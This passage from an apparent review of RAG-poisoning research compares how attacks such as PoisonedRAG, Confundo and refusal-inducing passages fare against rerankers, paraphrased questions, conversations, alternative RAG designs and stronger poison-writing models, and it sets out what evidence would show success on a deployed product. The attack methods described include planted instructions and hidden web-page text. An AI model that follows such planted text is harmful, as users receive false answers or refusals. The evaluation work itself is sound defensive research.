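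In Hu and colleagues' test, reranking reduced Confundo's ASR from 88% to 78% and left AuthChain's almost unchanged, at 55%. They explain that the order of the passages hardly affects the answer. This suggests that their reranker only reordered passages that the generator would have received anyway. A reranker can remove poison only if it selects from more passages than the generator receives.

Yin and colleagues measured the effects of reordering products and passing on fewer of them separately. When the reranker reordered ten products and passed on all ten, the attacks' average success rate rose by 16.5 points. Passing on only the top five then lowered it by 4.6 points. One attack's success rate fell by 17 points at this step, to below its level with no reranker.

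The rise probably depends on the kind of reranker. Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, both to rank the products and to write the recommendations. Text that manipulates the generator can manipulate such a reranker too. Attacks that used instructions or persuasive text gained 25.5 points on average, while those based on gradient searches gained 4.5. Nie and colleagues used MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base, specialised models that score how relevant a passage is to a question, so planted instructions may affect them less.

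A tester should therefore report the type of reranker, how many passages it receives and how many it passes on.

### Reworded questions and conversations

Users rarely ask a question in exactly the attacker's words. When Hu and colleagues paraphrased the questions, Confundo's attack success rate fell by about 7%, while the older attacks' rates fell by a further 40% to 50%.

In RSB, by contrast, paraphrasing did not change the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG. The difference may come from how easily the poison was retrieved. RSB planted five short passages per question, each beginning with the question, so they probably ranked well above the genuine ones. Hu and colleagues planted one text inside a longer document and retrieved only three chunks, so a small drop in similarity is more likely to push the poisoned chunk out of the results.

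With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, PoisonedRAG was less effective in RSB's test with five-turn conversations, which are closer to how people use chatbots. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures for Natural Questions to show how the result varied across seven generators. The last column assumes that no answer counted as both correct and a successful attack.

| Generator | Correct answer | Target answer | Neither |
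|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 26% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) but not the highest accuracy. It gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target answer on more than a third of questions, so its low ASR partly reflects refusals or other mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini gave the target answer more often but was also correct much more often.

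The poison may not have caused all of these failures. Three refusal attacks had a retrieval F1 of zero in the conversation test, so essentially none of their passages reached the generator, but the models still refused between 20% and 73% of the questions. As with Phantom in the paraphrasing test, something other than the poison seems to have caused many refusals, perhaps the conversation format or the rewriting of the last question. The ASRs for refusal attacks are therefore almost impossible to interpret without a clean run.

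Attacks that give the model direct instructions lost more effectiveness in conversations than PoisonedRAG did. With GPT-4o-mini, the ASR of one such attack fell from 94% for single questions to 17% in conversations, although its passages still ranked in the top five fairly often. The attack uses an instruction for answering a specific question, so unlike a false story, it depends on the question's wording, which changes in a conversation.

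### Systems that search differently or not at all

Zhang and colleagues also tested their attacks on six RAG systems with more elaborate designs. The table compares these systems with the standard one on Natural Questions. The refusal attack plants a passage that instructs the model not to answer.

| Design | How it differs from standard RAG | ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG | ASR of the refusal attack |
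|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 62% | 85% |
| AAR | Uses a retriever adapted to work with many generators | 66% | 87% |
| SuRe | Compares summaries of the evidence for several candidate answers | 48% | 47% |
| IRCoT | Keeps searching until it has an answer | 60% | 85% |
| RQ-RAG | Breaks the question into smaller ones | 70% | 2% |
| Adaptive-RAG | Uses a classifier to decide whether to search | 55% | 85% |
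| FLARE | Searches only if the model is unsure of its own answer | 11% | 2% |

RQ-RAG, which breaks the question into smaller ones, almost eliminated refusals but gave slightly more false answers than the standard system. A test with only one kind of attack could therefore make it look much safer or slightly less safe, depending on whether the attack aims to cause refusals or false answers.

FLARE did best against PoisonedRAG because it often didn't search. If the attack works equally well whenever the system searches, an ASR of 11% instead of 62% implies that FLARE searched for only about 18% of the questions. Adaptive-RAG can also skip the search, but the same calculation suggests that it searched for about 89%. Retrieving only when needed therefore protects a system only on the questions where it skips retrieval.

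Going without retrieval can also reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 correct passages per question to the collection, the standard system answered 89% of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, while FLARE, which missed some of the correct passages as well as the poisoned ones, answered 77%.

FLARE's protection would probably be weaker in many real deployments. The questions in Natural Questions are about facts on Wikipedia, and the model can answer many of them without searching. A company that uses RAG to answer questions about its own contracts or products needs the system to search nearly every time. Testers could check this by reporting how often the system searched, and the ASR on only the questions where it did.

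The attacks also carried over to systems that use images or act as agents. An adapted version of PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 66% to 85% across six models that answer questions about images. In agents that retrieve past solutions to guide new ones, ASR ranged from 25% to 67% across seven models.

### The models that write the poison and the models that read it

Test results depend on both the model that writes the poisoned passages and the model that answers the questions. RSB uses GPT-4o-mini for both by default. Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions but had other models write PoisonedRAG's false stories.

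| Model that wrote the poison | ASR with GPT-4o-mini answering |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The retriever returned similar shares of the passages in each case, so the stronger models seem to have written more convincing ones. Zhang and colleagues chose the weaker writer partly to save money. They estimate the attack on Natural Questions costs about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. The price difference matters for a benchmark with 15 datasets, but much less for an attacker interested in a few questions. RSB's headline figure for PoisonedRAG is therefore probably too low for an attacker willing to pay for a better model.

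Using a stronger generator did not help against the better poisoned passages. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, the attack success rate was between 81% and 84% for all four generators tested, including GPT-4.1 itself. Researchers who test each new generator on the same old passages may mistake outdated attacks for more resistant models.

Most published results are for models that are no longer current. Nie and colleagues' 2026 study used GPT-4o and Llama 2, and its newest generator, Qwen3-Max, dates from 2025. The tests with newer models don't show whether the risk has fallen. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded against GPT-5.2 on most HotpotQA questions, even with the TrustRAG defence. The attack success rate was much lower for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the building-rules test, but that test used a different attack, different documents and a different scoring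 rule. A fair comparison would need old and new generators in the same pipeline, with poisoned text written by a current model.

### From a laboratory pipeline to a deployed product

Three easily confused claims each need different evidence: that an attack works in a laboratory pipeline, that it works in a deployed product, and that it evades a particular defence in that product.

The studies by Nie, Hu, Yin, Zhang and their colleagues support only claims about laboratory conditions. Several used commercial models such as GPT-4o, but the researchers chose the documents, built the search system and decided which defences to switch on. RSB leaves out the original version of the RAG Paradox attack, which targets systems that cite live web pages, because the benchmark's document collections are offline.

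Of these experiments, one in *Confundo* comes closest to using a real website. Hu and colleagues made a home page for an invented academic and added poisoned text that visitors couldn't see. They present this as a way for website owners to protect their content from unauthorised use. A RAG system could answer 40 questions about the academic when built from the original page, but only two of them when built from the poisoned page. However, the team ran both the website and the RAG system, and they don't describe any filter on the RAG system. A system that indexed only visible text would not have received the poisoned text.

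To show that an attack works in a deployed product, a tester would have to publish a page, ask the product the same question before and after, and check that the page caused the change in the answer. Because answers can vary between attempts, the tester would need to repeat the question many times and ideally also publish a harmless control page. A false answer that appeared only after publication and cited the planted page would be good evidence that the attack had worked.

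A successful attack on a deployed product would be weak evidence of evasion, because the product might have no poisoning filter, or one that doesn't check web results. To claim that the attack evaded a specific defence, the tester would need to know that the defence was switched on, examined the planted page and let it through. Outsiders can rarely find this out, so the tester would usually need the operator's help, such as access to the filter's logs.

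Failed attempts are just as hard to interpret. If the product keeps giving the correct answer, a filter may have blocked the poisoned page, but the search engine may also never have indexed it, the reranker may have dropped it, or the generator may have received it but given more weight to other sources.
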